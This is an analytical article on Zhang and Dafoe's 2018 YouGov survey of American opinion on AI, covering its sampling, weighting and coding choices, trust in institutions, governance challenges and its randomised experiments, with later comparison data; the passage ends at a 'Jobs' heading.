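# Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey of American opinion on artificial intelligence

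## How the 2018 survey was made and how its figures are calculated

In June 2018 the polling company YouGov gave 2,000 American adults a long questionnaire about artificial intelligence (AI). The questions covered support for developing AI, trust in the institutions that might build or oversee it, the policy problems it raises, its effect on jobs, and when machines might outperform people at most work. Zhang and Dafoe published the results in January 2019 in a report titled *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Bloomberg, Vox, Axios and the MIT Technology Review covered the findings. Some of the most quotable figures depend on how Zhang and Dafoe coded the answers, so the method matters more here than in an ordinary poll.

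When the survey ran, Baobao Zhang was a doctoral candidate in political science at Yale and a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Allan Dafoe directed. GovAI was then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and is now an independent non-profit. Zhang is now an associate professor at Syracuse University, according to the Maxwell School's page *Baobao Zhang*. In 2020, Zhang and Dafoe published a conference paper on the governance questions. Dafoe is now Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind, according to the Oxford Martin School's page *Allan Dafoe*. Google was one of the companies whose trustworthiness respondents rated, but Dafoe worked at Oxford at the time.

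The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and the foundation Good Ventures paid for the research. Good Ventures also lists a gift of £323,646 to Oxford, made under a programme on the potential risks of advanced AI, for work led by Dafoe on the technology's global politics.

Zhang and Dafoe ran the survey because public opinion had shaped American policy on immigration, trade and climate change but had played little part in discussions of AI. They expected it to play a larger part, and hoped to inform policy and learn where the public lacked information. Since few people had studied the subject, they chose breadth over depth. They called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive" and mostly just reported the results.

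### From 2,387 interviews to a weighted sample of 2,000

YouGov conducted the survey online between 6 and 14 June 2018. It drew respondents from a panel, a large pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. These volunteers differ from the general population, so YouGov corrected for the difference in two stages.

YouGov first selected respondents by matching. It drew a reference group from the 2016 American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, so that the group had the make-up of the adult population. It then interviewed 2,387 panel members and kept the 2,000 who best matched the reference group on gender, age, race and education. The result is a matched sample, a set of respondents picked from a panel to resemble a random sample on chosen traits.

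In the second stage, YouGov weighted the respondents, counting each as more or less than one person so that groups with too few members in the sample regained their proper share. It pooled the 2,000 respondents with the reference group and used age, gender, race or ethnicity, years of education and region to estimate how likely each person was to belong to the reference group. It then sorted everyone into ten bands by this estimate and weighted the sample to give each band its correct size. Finally, it adjusted the weights for 2016 presidential vote choice and for all 128 combinations of gender with four categories each of age, race and education. Each combination had about 16 respondents on average.

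Weighting changed the results very little, because matching had already made most of the adjustment needed. Support for developing AI is 40.9% with weights and 41.3% without them.

Zhang and Dafoe call the survey nationally representative, as is usual for a sample like this. The description holds for the traits used in the matching and weighting. It holds for opinions only if panel members think much as other Americans of the same age, race, gender and education do. That is plausible for many topics but a little less so for AI. People who never go online could not take part, and YouGov did not adjust for income, religion or technical background. People with technical experience are more supportive of AI than others, so if the panel held too many of them, the survey would overstate support for AI and the matching and weighting would not correct the error.

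Before looking at the data, the researchers posted their analysis plan on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. Pre-registration stops researchers from trying one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant. In the 2019 report, they promised to release the data six months later, and GovAI's web version of the method appendix now points to the data and analysis code on Harvard Dataverse, a public archive. The report also includes a table for each question showing the share of respondents who chose each answer, with "I don't know" listed separately. Anyone can use these tables to redo the main calculations under different rules.

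### Most people saw only part of the questionnaire

Zhang and Dafoe fit so many topics into one sitting by showing each person a random selection from the longer lists. Each respondent rated whether five of 15 institutions could be trusted to develop AI in the public's best interests. Respondents also considered five of 15 global risks, three of five issues on which the United States and China might cooperate, and five of 13 policy problems, which the report calls governance challenges.

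Many figures therefore rest on 600 to 800 people. Group sizes run from 597 to 730 for trust to develop AI and from 738 to 807 for the governance challenges. (The global risks contain an oddity: 1,073 people rated food crises, while no other risk drew more than 666.)

A second trust question was about managing the development and use of AI. The report's main text gives 15 institutions for this question too, but the questionnaire lists 13. The questionnaire must be right, because the ratings for the 13 add up to exactly 10,000, or five for each of 2,000 people.

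A survey figure would fall within the margin of error of the true population value in 95 of 100 repeated random samples. The margins in the table use the standard formula, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of people and p is the share choosing an answer, set here to one half. Zhang and Dafoe did not calculate these margins, and accounting for the survey's weighting would widen them somewhat.

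| Who answered | People | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,000 | ±2.2 |
| Those shown one governance challenge | 738–807 | ±3.4 to ±3.6 |
| Those rating one institution, trust to manage AI | 713–827 | ±3.4 to ±3.7 |
| Those rating one institution, trust to develop AI | 597–730 | ±3.6 to ±4.0 |
| One group in a four-group experiment | about 500 | ±4.4 |
| People with a computer science or engineering degree | 195 | ±7.0 |
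| People aged 73 or older | 176 | ±7.4 |
| Degree-holders rating one institution, trust to develop AI | about 65 | ±12 |

Zhang and Dafoe also report average trust scores on a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 3 (a great deal of confidence), with margins of error of 0.06 to 0.08.

Comparisons between items are less certain than the figures for single items. When two institutions each have about 650 raters, a gap of less than about five percentage points could easily be due to chance. The raters are mostly different people, since only about 190 respondents would have rated any particular pair of institutions. The survey assigned institutions to respondents at random, so the difference in raters adds noise but should not favour one institution over another.

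Results for the small subgroups need even more caution, and one of the larger subgroups has a misleading name. The group with "computer science or programming experience" has 735 people, more than a third of the sample. In the answer table, 501 people ticked "at least one college-level course in computer science" and only 222 ticked "programming experience". The group evidently includes anyone with some technical schooling, and many of its members may never have written software for a living.

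The survey also includes several experiments, in which the researchers randomly assign respondents to read different wordings or texts and compare the groups' answers. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a large enough gap between their answers suggests that the wording or text caused it. Testing whether a text affected the people who read it does not depend much on how well the panel represents the country.

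### Seven bands for every probability

Several questions ask how likely something is. Zhang and Dafoe told respondents to use a slider from 0% to 100%, but the answers come in seven bands. The researchers replaced each band with its midpoint before calculating any figures.

| Answer | Counted as |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely: less than 5% | 2.5% |
| Unlikely: 5–20% | 12.5% |
| Somewhat unlikely: 20–40% | 30% |
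| Equally likely as unlikely: 40–60% | 50% |
| Somewhat likely: 60–80% | 70% |
| Likely: 80–95% | 87.5% |
| Very likely: more than 95% | 97.5% |

Using midpoints causes little distortion in the middle of the scale, but at the ends it hides differences that may matter a good deal. For example, a person who thinks a catastrophe has a one in ten thousand chance of happening counts the same as a person who thinks it has a one in thirty chance.

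There is also evidence that people did not use the scale literally. Added together, the average answers to the global-risk questions imply that about eight of the 15 risks will each do significant harm to at least a tenth of humanity within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may believe the world is in worse shape than it is, or may take "significant negative impact" to mean something mild. People may also have tended to choose the middle option, 40–60%, so the researchers warn against reading the likelihoods as absolute. Rankings of one risk against another are more reliable.

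### What happened to "I don't know"

Almost every question offered "I don't know" as an answer. Just under 10% of people chose it on support for developing AI, about 13% on the ten-year forecast of advanced machine intelligence, and 27% on the quality of Chinese AI research. The percentages in the answer tables count these people as a separate category. For means, medians and regressions (calculations that estimate how an answer varies with one trait, such as age or income, while holding the other traits constant), Zhang and Dafoe replaced "I don't know" and skipped answers with the weighted average of all the other answers. This keeps all 2,000 people in the analysis. They drew on an established set of procedures from a Columbia University laboratory in choosing how to handle such answers.

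An invented example shows the side effect. Seven people estimate the chance of some event. Five of them answer, and their bands convert to 30, 50, 50, 70 and 70. The mean is 54 and the median, the middle value, is 50. The other two don't know, so each receives the mean:

- Before recoding: 30, 50, **50**, 70, 70. Mean 54, median 50.
- After recoding: 30, 50, 50, **54**, 54, 70, 70. Mean 54, median 54.

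The mean is unchanged, as it always is when the filled-in value is the mean. But the median is now 54, which no respondent could have chosen because it is not one of the seven midpoints. The same is true of the survey's published median forecast of a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028.

The recoding also changes the means for the lists of institutions. The answer tables indicate that Zhang and Dafoe filled in missing ratings with the average across all institutions, roughly 1.3 on the 0-to-3 scale, rather than each institution's own average; that assumption reproduces their published scores to within about a hundredth of a point. This pulls every institution's score towards the overall average. Among people who rated Facebook as a developer of AI, the average is 0.79, against a published 0.85. For university researchers it is 1.60, against a published 1.56. The order at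 the top and bottom stays the same, but the published gap between the most and least trusted institutions is smaller than the gap among people who gave ratings.

The recoding shrinks the measured effects in experiments in a similar way, because everyone who answers "don't know" gets the same value whichever text they read. If 13% of each group don't know, the measured difference between the groups falls by 13%. The margin of error falls in about the same proportion, so the recoding makes an effect look smaller but rarely changes whether it is statistically significant. Where more than a tenth of the answers were missing, the researchers also added a marker for missing answers to their regressions and checked that the different texts had not caused more "don't know" answers.

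### Signs of inattention

The median respondent finished in 13 minutes. The mean was 105 minutes, presumably because some people left the questionnaire open and came back much later. Answers to one question gave Zhang and Dafoe reason to suspect that some respondents were careless. They showed each person one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and asked them to tick which of ten technologies use it. Among those who saw "robotics", only 62% ticked social robots and 68% ticked industrial robots, although both names include the word "robots".

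The researchers were suspicious of both very fast and very slow respondents, and found that completion time predicted how many boxes people ticked. In their regression, the problem is almost entirely among the fast respondents. For people who saw the term "artificial intelligence", the equation predicts about 3.2 ticks from someone who finished in five minutes and about 5.4 from someone who took 13 minutes, with almost no change beyond that. Part of this difference may simply be because ticking more boxes takes longer.

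The analysis includes the respondents who answered quickly. In a tick-box question, an unticked box counts as a "no", so rushed answers probably make the shares of Americans who recognise AI in everyday products too low. When people had to pick one answer from a scale, rushing is more likely to add noise or to increase the number who chose the middle option or "I don't know".

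## Direct questions on support for AI, policy problems and trust in institutions

### Support for developing AI

In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, almost twice as many Americans supported developing AI (41%) as opposed it (22%), while 28% took neither side and 10% did not know. Strong views were less common, with 13% strongly in support and 9% strongly opposed. The mean response was 0.25 on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

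Respondents had just read a short definition of AI and five examples of its uses, drawn at random from a list of 14. Most of the uses were helpful or harmless, such as blocking spam, translating languages, diagnosing skin cancer and predicting which films someone will like. The most contentious was probably identifying people from their photos. No example involved weapons, and only one, running factories and warehouses, might have made people think of lost jobs. The examples probably raised support, but we can't tell by how much because everyone saw five of them. However, the questionnaire opened with global risks, and 573 respondents had already rated the harmful consequences of AI.

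Zhang and Dafoe cite a differently worded 2017 Morning Consult survey in which 51% supported continuing AI research and 31% opposed it. Supporters led by 20 percentage points in that survey, close to their 19-point lead in the 2018 survey.

Support varied a good deal between groups. The table shows the widest gaps and the difference that remains in a regression on all the measured traits. Regression differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the answers are. One standard deviation is about 1.1 points on the five-point scale, calculated from the answer table.

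| Groups compared | Share supporting AI | Difference with other traits held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science or programming experience, or none | 58% and 31% | 0.30 |
| College degree, or high school or less | 57% and 29% | 0.18 |
| Income above $100,000, or below $30,000 | 59% and 33% | 0.16 |
| Men and women | 47% and 35% | 0.17 |

The raw education gap in support is more than twice as wide as the gender gap, but the two are about equal in the regression. Much of the education gap therefore overlaps with other differences, such as graduates' higher incomes and greater experience with computers. Democrats were also more supportive than Republicans (by 0.20), people without a religion more than Christians (0.16), and people under 38 more than those aged 38 to 72 (0.16 to 0.18). Race and employment made no clear difference.

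Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people whose jobs are easier to automate may be less supportive of AI, since women and workers with low pay or little education face a higher risk of automation. They did not measure that risk for individual respondents. They also offer a broader explanation for the gender gap, which is that American women are warier than men of several technologies, including genetically modified food, nuclear power and fracking. None of these traits is a good predictor of an individual's view, as all of them together account for about a tenth of the variation in support, an estimate derived from the regression's test statistic.

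### Thirteen governance challenges

Each respondent read short descriptions of five governance challenges and answered three questions about each. Two asked how likely the challenge was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, one in the United States and the other around the world, using the seven probability bands. The third asked how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage the challenge carefully, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). The means below come from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, and the last column comes from the answer tables.

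| Governance challenge | Likelihood, US | Likelihood, world | Mean importance (0–3) | "Very important" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 69% | 71% | 2.56 | 59% |
| Digital manipulation | 69% | 71% | 2.53 | 58% |
| Data privacy | 67% | 69% | 2.62 | 64% |
| Cyber attacks | 66% | 69% | 2.59 | 62% |
| Technological unemployment | 62% | 65% | 2.50 | 54% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 62% | 61% | 2.56 | 59% |
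| Value alignment | 60% | 64% | 2.55 | 56% |
| Disease diagnosis | 60% | 63% | 2.52 | 56% |
| US–China arms race | 60% | 63% | 2.52 | 56% |
| Hiring bias | 60% | 62% | 2.54 | 57% |
| Criminal justice bias | 56% | 58% | 2.53 | 56% |
| Critical AI systems failure | 55% | 58% | 2.47 | 53% |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 62% | 2.58 | 58% |

Respondents rated surveillance, digital manipulation, data privacy and cyber attacks as clearly more likely to affect people than the other challenges. Zhang and Dafoe note that the media were covering all four heavily at the time. Respondents thought most of the challenges were slightly more likely to affect people around the world than people in the United States. The difference was large only for autonomous weapons, at 7.6 points.

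Respondents rated the challenges about equally important. For every challenge, more than half chose the top answer, which left little room for differences, and the means range only from 2.47 to 2.62. With about 750 people rating each challenge, a gap of less than about 0.08 could easily be due to chance. Data privacy really did rank above technological unemployment, but the order in the middle of the list means very little. Asking people to choose between the challenges would have revealed more about their priorities.

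Respondents rated value alignment (making sure that AI systems act in accordance with human values) as more important than critical AI systems failure, even though the description of critical failure mentions a worry that 10% or more of all humans could die. The description of value alignment mentions AI making decisions that go against its users' values, "such as physically harming people". Zhang and Dafoe infer that respondents took probability into account and gave less weight to a catastrophe they thought unlikely. On this reading, a low importance score does not mean that people would consider the event unimportant if it happened.

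The explanation is plausible but has limited support. Respondents thought a critical failure was five percentage points less likely than a value alignment problem. But they thought autonomous weapons were just as unlikely, and still ranked them third in importance. Across all 13 challenges, the correlation between rated likelihood in the United States and rated importance is only 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Respondents gave critical failure an average likelihood of 55%, but they probably weren't picturing the deaths of 10% of humanity. Many may have been thinking of a failed power grid or hospital network, which the description also mentions. The gap in importance between the two challenges is 0.08, which may be too small to need an explanation.

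Importance ratings varied much more between respondents than between challenges. About 85% of respondents aged 73 or older called the typical challenge very important, compared with about 40% of those under 38. People with a computer science or engineering degree were less concerned than others. Their ratings were 0.35 points lower in the regression, more than twice the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated challenges, though this coefficient strictly applies to hiring bias, the baseline challenge. Zhang and Dafoe also name programming experience as a strong predictor, but its coefficient in their table is −0.01.

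### Trust to develop AI and trust to manage it

Respondents who wanted these problems managed carefully had modest confidence in the institutions that might manage them. For both trust questions, the table combines respondents with "a great deal" and "a fair amount" of confidence. A dash means the question did not include that institution.

| Institution | Trust to develop AI | Trust to manage AI |
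|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | – |
| US military | 49% | – |
| Tech companies | 44% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 38% |
| International research organisation (e.g. CERN) | 41% | 37% |
| Amazon | 40% | 35% |
| Non-profit AI research organisation (e.g. OpenAI) | 40% | – |
| Google | 39% | 33% |
| Apple | 37% | 33% |
| US civilian government | 30% | – |
| Facebook | 19% | 21% |
| Partnership on AI | – | 39% |
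| Non-government scientific organisation (e.g. AAAI) | – | 38% |
| United Nations | – | 29% |
| US federal government | – | 27% |
| US state governments | – | 27% |

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, AAAI is a scientific association for AI researchers, and the Partnership on AI brings together technology companies, academics and civil society groups. The text of the 2019 report puts trust in tech companies to manage AI at 41% and trust in the federal government to do so at 26%, but the figures in its answer tables add up to 42% and 27%.

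Zhang and Dafoe write that university researchers were the only institution that a majority trusted to develop AI, which is true if people who answered "I don't know" are counted in the total. Among those who gave a rating, five institutions reach a majority: university researchers (59%), the military (56%), non-profits (52%), and international research organisations and tech companies (both 51%). Including the "I don't know" answers lowers the percentages most for unfamiliar organisations, since 23% of people had no view on non-profits. No institution reaches a majority on trust to manage AI by either method. When "I don't know" answers are excluded, tech companies lose their small lead over the scientific association and the Partnership on AI, and all three are at 48%.

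The finding most relevant to policy is that the public trusted tech companies more than the federal government to manage AI, by 15 points. That gap is far too wide to be due to chance, but it shrinks when the survey names specific companies. "Tech companies" in general scored higher than any named company. The five named companies averaged 32%, only five points above the federal government, and Facebook fell below it. People may think of the industry's products when they read the general term and of particular scandals when they read a company's name.

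Trust also differs from a preference about who should be in charge. A person can have little confidence in the federal government and still prefer government regulation to companies regulating themselves. When a 2018 Brookings poll asked who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed, half of respondents did not know or would not answer. Respondents to Zhang and Dafoe's survey may also have given their general opinion of each institution, with little thought about AI. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, large majorities trusted the military and scientists to act in the public interest, and 73% had little or no confidence in elected officials.

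Two of the scores reflect when the survey was run. It took place two months after Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy at the centre of a leak of Facebook users' data. The scandal cannot fully explain Facebook's low score, however. Zhang and Dafoe (2020) point out in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that Facebook also scored much lower than the other institutions in a pilot they ran in July 2017. OpenAI was a non-profit in 2018, and the survey named it only as an example of one. Respondents who moved the cursor over the name saw a note describing it as seeking to develop safe AI. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new structure that allowed investors a capped profit. The 40% is therefore a rating of non-profit AI research, and a poor guide to what Americans thought of OpenAI once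 it became widely known.

AI researchers differed from the public in which institutions they trusted. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Dafoe and four colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences. These researchers had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. The public ranked the American military near the top for trust and the United Nations near the bottom, but shared the researchers' low trust in Facebook.

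### Does trust predict support for AI?

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and Dafoe report that trust in the institutions developing or managing AI does not predict support for it. In contrast, studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology have found that people who trust the institutions behind a technology are more willing to see it developed. Zhang and Dafoe did not include their analysis in their pre-registration, and they call it exploratory.

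The analysis may not have tested the claim at all. The researchers sorted the institutions into four types: US government, international, corporate and other, with "other" as the baseline. In their table for trust to develop AI, the coefficients are −0.02 for corporate actors and −0.01 for both international and US government actors. None of these differs reliably from zero, and neither do the coefficients for trust to manage AI.

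These coefficients may describe only the type of institution that a person happened to rate, and leave out how much the person trusted it. Both tables report 79 degrees of freedom, which here means the number of terms in the equation apart from the intercept. That number fits the following list exactly:

- 3 terms for the type of institution
- 19 terms for demographic traits
- 57 terms for every combination of a type and a trait (3 × 19)

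A term for the trust rating itself would bring the total to at least 80. Zhang and Dafoe's regression on the importance of governance challenges has the same structure, with 12 challenges, 19 traits and 228 combinations making up its 259 degrees of freedom. The intercept is another clue because it is 0.26 in both trust tables, almost the same as average support for AI in the whole survey.

If this reconstruction is right, the result was bound to be null. The survey assigned institutions at random, so people who rated Google should support AI about as much as people who rated the United Nations, however closely trust and support are linked. The analysis code could show whether the reconstruction is right, but the printed tables can't, because they list only the intercept and three of the 79 terms. Until someone checks the code, the paper is weak evidence that trust and support are unrelated.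 A better test, which anyone could run on the public data, would be to average each person's ratings, adjust for which institutions they rated, and compare the result with their support for AI.

Later evidence suggests a modest link between trust in other people and support for AI. In *Support for AI Development* (2024, updated June 2026), the sociologist Jones asked Americans whether most people can be trusted. On a scale from −3 to 3, average support for further AI development was 1.11 among those who said yes and 0.89 among those who said that one can't be too careful. Willingness to take risks had a stronger association with support, which was 0.20 higher for each extra point on a scale from 0 to 10. The trust question concerned people in general rather than institutions such as Google or Congress, and Jones recommends studying institutional trust directly.

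### Support since 2018

Jones's paper, which was inspired by Zhang and Dafoe's survey, also comes closest to continuing the 2018 support question, though the wording has changed. The 2018 survey asked how much people supported or opposed the development of AI. Between 2020 and 2022, Jones asked a nearly identical question every week, with seven answer options instead of five. Since April 2024, an automated system has asked 11 new people a day how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence".

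On the scale from −3 to 3, average support on the daily question was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the 30 days to 31 May 2026. Jones estimates that support rose until about April 2025 and then fell by roughly one point a year. In June 2026, he predicted that the average would be 0.01 in December 2026 and negative in 2027.

Any comparison between these figures and the 2018 mean is little more than a guess. Measured as a share of the distance from neutral to the strongest possible support, support was 13% in the 2018 survey, 16% in Jones's weekly survey of April 2022, and, in the daily tracker, 33% in spring 2024 and 15% in May 2026. Taken literally, these figures mean that support rose and then returned to roughly its old level. But people tend to agree with statements put to them, which would raise the tracker's figures, and Jones's respondents read no list of helpful uses, which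 would lower their figure relative to 2018. Jones's respondents also come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and only about 5% of them are 65 or older. The tracker's fall since 2025 is good evidence of a decline in support because the question and the source of respondents stayed the same.

The demographics of support for AI have changed more clearly. Men are still more favourable than women, at 1.34 against 0.67 on Jones's scale. But Democrats were more supportive than Republicans in 2018, and Republicans have been more supportive since December 2024, just after they won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Younger people were also more supportive in 2018, whereas in the tracker support is slightly higher among older people and has fallen faster among the young. Unlike Zhang and Dafoe, Jones did not adjust for income or education, so the size of these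 reversals is uncertain. Still, they suggest that the demographic pattern of 2018 was not fixed.

Other research also finds a wary public. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, conclude that people in the United States and Britain are more concerned than optimistic about AI's impact. They also call for standardised surveys repeated over time, since such data are scarce. Trust in institutions would be especially hard to track with the 2018 questions, because Facebook's parent company is now called Meta and few people would still consider OpenAI a typical non-profit.

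People's reasons for their answers are also changing. Jones invited respondents to explain their views, and almost 6,000 did. The odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity grew more than sixfold with each year of Jones's survey. The 2018 survey asked about 13 governance challenges, none of which concerned AI's use of resources.

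## Randomised experiments on careful management, China and jobs

Five questions in the 2018 survey were randomised experiments. Four tested whether changing a few words alters people's answers. The fifth, on an arms race with China, tested whether arguments change people's minds.

### Careful management

Zhang and Dafoe found that 82% of Americans think AI and robots require careful management. The statement they used came from a 2017 Eurobarometer, one of the European Commission's opinion surveys. About a third of their respondents read that AI requires careful management, a third that robots do, and a third that both do. Agreement was 84% for AI and 82% for each of the other two versions. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 15% of the time (p = 0.146), so Zhang and Dafoe combined the three groups.

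In the EU, 88% had agreed. The last column, calculated from the answer tables, shows that the entire six-point gap comes from people who said they did not know.

| | Agree | Disagree | Don't know | Agree, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | 82% | 6% | 12% | 93% |
| European Union, 2017 | 88% | 7% | 5% | 93% |

Of the 28 countries then in the EU, only Romania and Hungary had lower agreement than the United States. Excluding "don't know" answers, the United States moves up to about tenth from the bottom, level with Malta. Eurobarometer interviewed people face to face, and clicking "I don't know" on a screen may be easier than saying it to an interviewer.

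A newer Eurobarometer, published in February 2025, found slightly less agreement. *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, a summary by the polling company Verian, puts agreement at 84%, with 51% in total agreement. The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the same 84% as wanting careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace. If the survey question also included those words, the result is only roughly comparable with 2017. An increase in "don't know" answers could also explain some of the four-point fall.

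The near-unanimous agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the statement doesn't specify who would manage AI, how, or with what trade-offs. Hardly anyone favours careless management, so people who want the government to license AI developers can agree with the statement, and so can people who want companies to test their own products without other oversight. People's tendency to agree with statements also pushes the figure up, and this question had no neutral option. Giving some respondents the opposite statement would have shown how strong that tendency was. The tendency has limits, since only about a quarter of the same people agreed that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates.

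### Which products count as AI

In another experiment, each person saw one of four technology terms, without a definition, and ticked the products they thought used it. All ten products on the list used AI or machine learning. Of the 493 people who saw "artificial intelligence", more than half ticked each of social robots (64%), virtual assistants such as Siri (63%), driverless cars (56%), smart speakers (55%) and autonomous drones (53%). Far fewer ticked the software that many of them probably used every day.

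| Product | "Artificial intelligence" | "Automation" | "Machine learning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | 63% | 67% | 59% |
| Smart speakers | 55% | 61% | 47% |
| Facebook photo tagging | 36% | 44% | 35% |
| Google Search | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| Google Translate | 29% | 45% | 33% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% | 45% | 38% |

Zhang and Dafoe offer three explanations for the low figures. The first is inattention, which certainly lowered them. But the survey shuffled the order of the products, so inattention can't explain why the same people ticked virtual assistants more than twice as often as recommendations.

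Their second explanation is that people knew little about the technology. In 2017 nearly half of Americans told Morning Consult that they were unfamiliar with AI, and only 9% of the British public had heard of machine learning. The survey answers fit this explanation well. Machine learning is a branch of AI, so any product that uses it also uses AI. Yet people were about ten percentage points more likely to tick Google Search and recommendations when asked about "machine learning" than when asked about "artificial intelligence", a statistically significant difference.

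The third is the "AI effect", people's habit of no longer calling something AI once it becomes commonplace. This fits search engines but not virtual assistants, which were also commonplace by 2018 and which most people recognised as AI. The products people most often recognised as AI talk or move, which may be a better clue. A voice or body can suggest a mind, and a list of film recommendations has neither. Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from surveys around the world that the public tends to anthropomorphise AI, while AI researchers do not.

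### American and Chinese AI research

About half of the respondents rated AI research and development in the United States against that of other industrialised countries, and the other half rated China's. In the first group, 46% called American research above average or the best in the world, while 53% of the second group gave China's one of those ratings. The difference is statistically significant, and it grows to 60% against 72% when people who answered "don't know" are excluded. China's lead comes entirely from "above average" ratings, since slightly more people called the United States the best in the world (10%) than said the same of China (7%).

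Zhang and Dafoe conclude that Americans underestimate both countries, which led the world in AI research by almost any measure of total output. At one of the main AI conferences in 2017, 34% of presenters worked in the United States and 23% in China. The clearest errors came from the 31% of respondents who rated the United States average or below and the 21% who rated China that way. It is less clear that people were wrong to withhold the top rating from China, because only one country can be the best and on these figures it was not China.

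No respondents in 2018 compared the two countries directly. In June 2026, 3,488 adults did so for Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Of these, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% considered them about equal, and 33% were not sure. Respondents in both surveys leaned towards China, but the wider margin in 2026 is poor evidence that opinion has shifted, because somebody who thought China slightly ahead would choose China in Pew's survey and could have rated both countries "above average" in 2018.

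People who believe China leads do not necessarily feel strongly about overtaking it. Pew Research Center found that 43% consider it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader, while 22% consider it not too important or not at all important. The share who consider it extremely or very important is 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, and it rises from 26% of adults under 30 to 56% of those 65 and older.

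### The arms-race experiment

In the most ambitious experiment, everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. The other three groups, of about 500 each, read one further text:

- **Nationalist:** Some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more so that the United States stays ahead. A leaked memo by a National Security Council official compares China's programme to the Manhattan Project.
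- **War risk:** The two countries may rush to deploy military AI that they do not fully understand or control, with catastrophic accidents as a result. Elon Musk warns that competition for AI superiority is the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity:** The same warning about accidents, followed by Stephen Hawking, who says that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but that researchers can also create it for the good of the world.

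Everyone then responded to two policy statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if doing so may worsen the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it has to give up some American advantages. The figures below come from the answer tables. The means run from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with "I don't know" recoded to the overall average as in the original analysis.

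| Text | Agree: invest more | Mean: invest more | Agree: cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49.4% | 0.61 | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 0.54 | 45.9% |
| War risk | 46.1% | 0.45 | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 0.60 | 51.2% |

Zhang and Dafoe report that only the war-risk text had an effect, and that it reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%". This figure matches the relative fall in the mean response, from about 0.61 to 0.45. The share of respondents who agreed fell by about three percentage points, from 49% to 46%. A reader could easily mistake the 27% for the share of supporters who changed their minds, or for a fall in support of 27 percentage points.

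A percentage fall in such a mean has little meaning, because it depends on which answer is numbered zero. If the researchers had numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, the means would be 3.61 and 3.45, and the fall would be under 5%. The strength of feeling did change, with strong agreement falling from 23% to 18% and disagreement of either kind rising from 14% to 20%.

Even this small effect may be due to chance. A rough calculation from the answer tables gives a p-value of about 0.02, which would normally count as significant for a single test, but three texts and two statements make six comparisons. Zhang and Dafoe used a stricter threshold elsewhere in the survey when they ran many tests at once, and the same rule here would require a p-value below 0.008. The common-humanity text contained the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents but left support for investment almost unchanged.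 Either Musk's quotation lowered support, or Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled the effect of the warning, or the difference is mostly noise. The two warnings together lowered the mean by about 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.

The experiment may, however, have understated the effect of a warning. Among the governance challenges, the description of the US–China arms race used the same sentences about catastrophic accidents as the experiment's warning, and 766 respondents read it. The questionnaire appears to have put the governance challenges before the experiment. If so, well over a third of the control group had already read the warning they were not supposed to see.

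The near-equal support for the two policies is a more reliable result. The correlation between people's answers to the two statements was only −0.05, so people who wanted more military investment were about as likely as others to want cooperation. Zhang and Dafoe add that 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured investment. That figure looks too low, because with a correlation near zero and almost half of all respondents in favour of investment, it should be close to half. Either way, many people wanted both, although each statement described a drawback for the other goal.

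Respondents doubted that the US and China would cooperate. On average, they put the likelihood of cooperation at 48% for making AI safe and aligned with human values, the highest of five issues, and at 40% for preventing intrusive surveillance, the lowest. Zhang and Dafoe call the low figure for surveillance unsurprising, given the countries' different stances on human rights. But respondents gave a similar figure for guaranteeing a good standard of living for people who lose their jobs to automation, where human rights are a less obvious obstacle. Perhaps they saw this as something each country would do for itself.

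According to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority of American voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules for AI even if these might let China take the lead. Unlike the 2018 survey, that poll forced a choice, and it asked about rules in general rather than weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) covers 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, and six military uses of AI. Its researchers expected people who see more risk in AI to support these uses less, but found that they supported them more. This correlation does not show what effect a warning would have, but it gives some reason to doubt that frightening people about AI will turn them against military AI, since frightened people may also want their own country to be well armed.

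### Jobs

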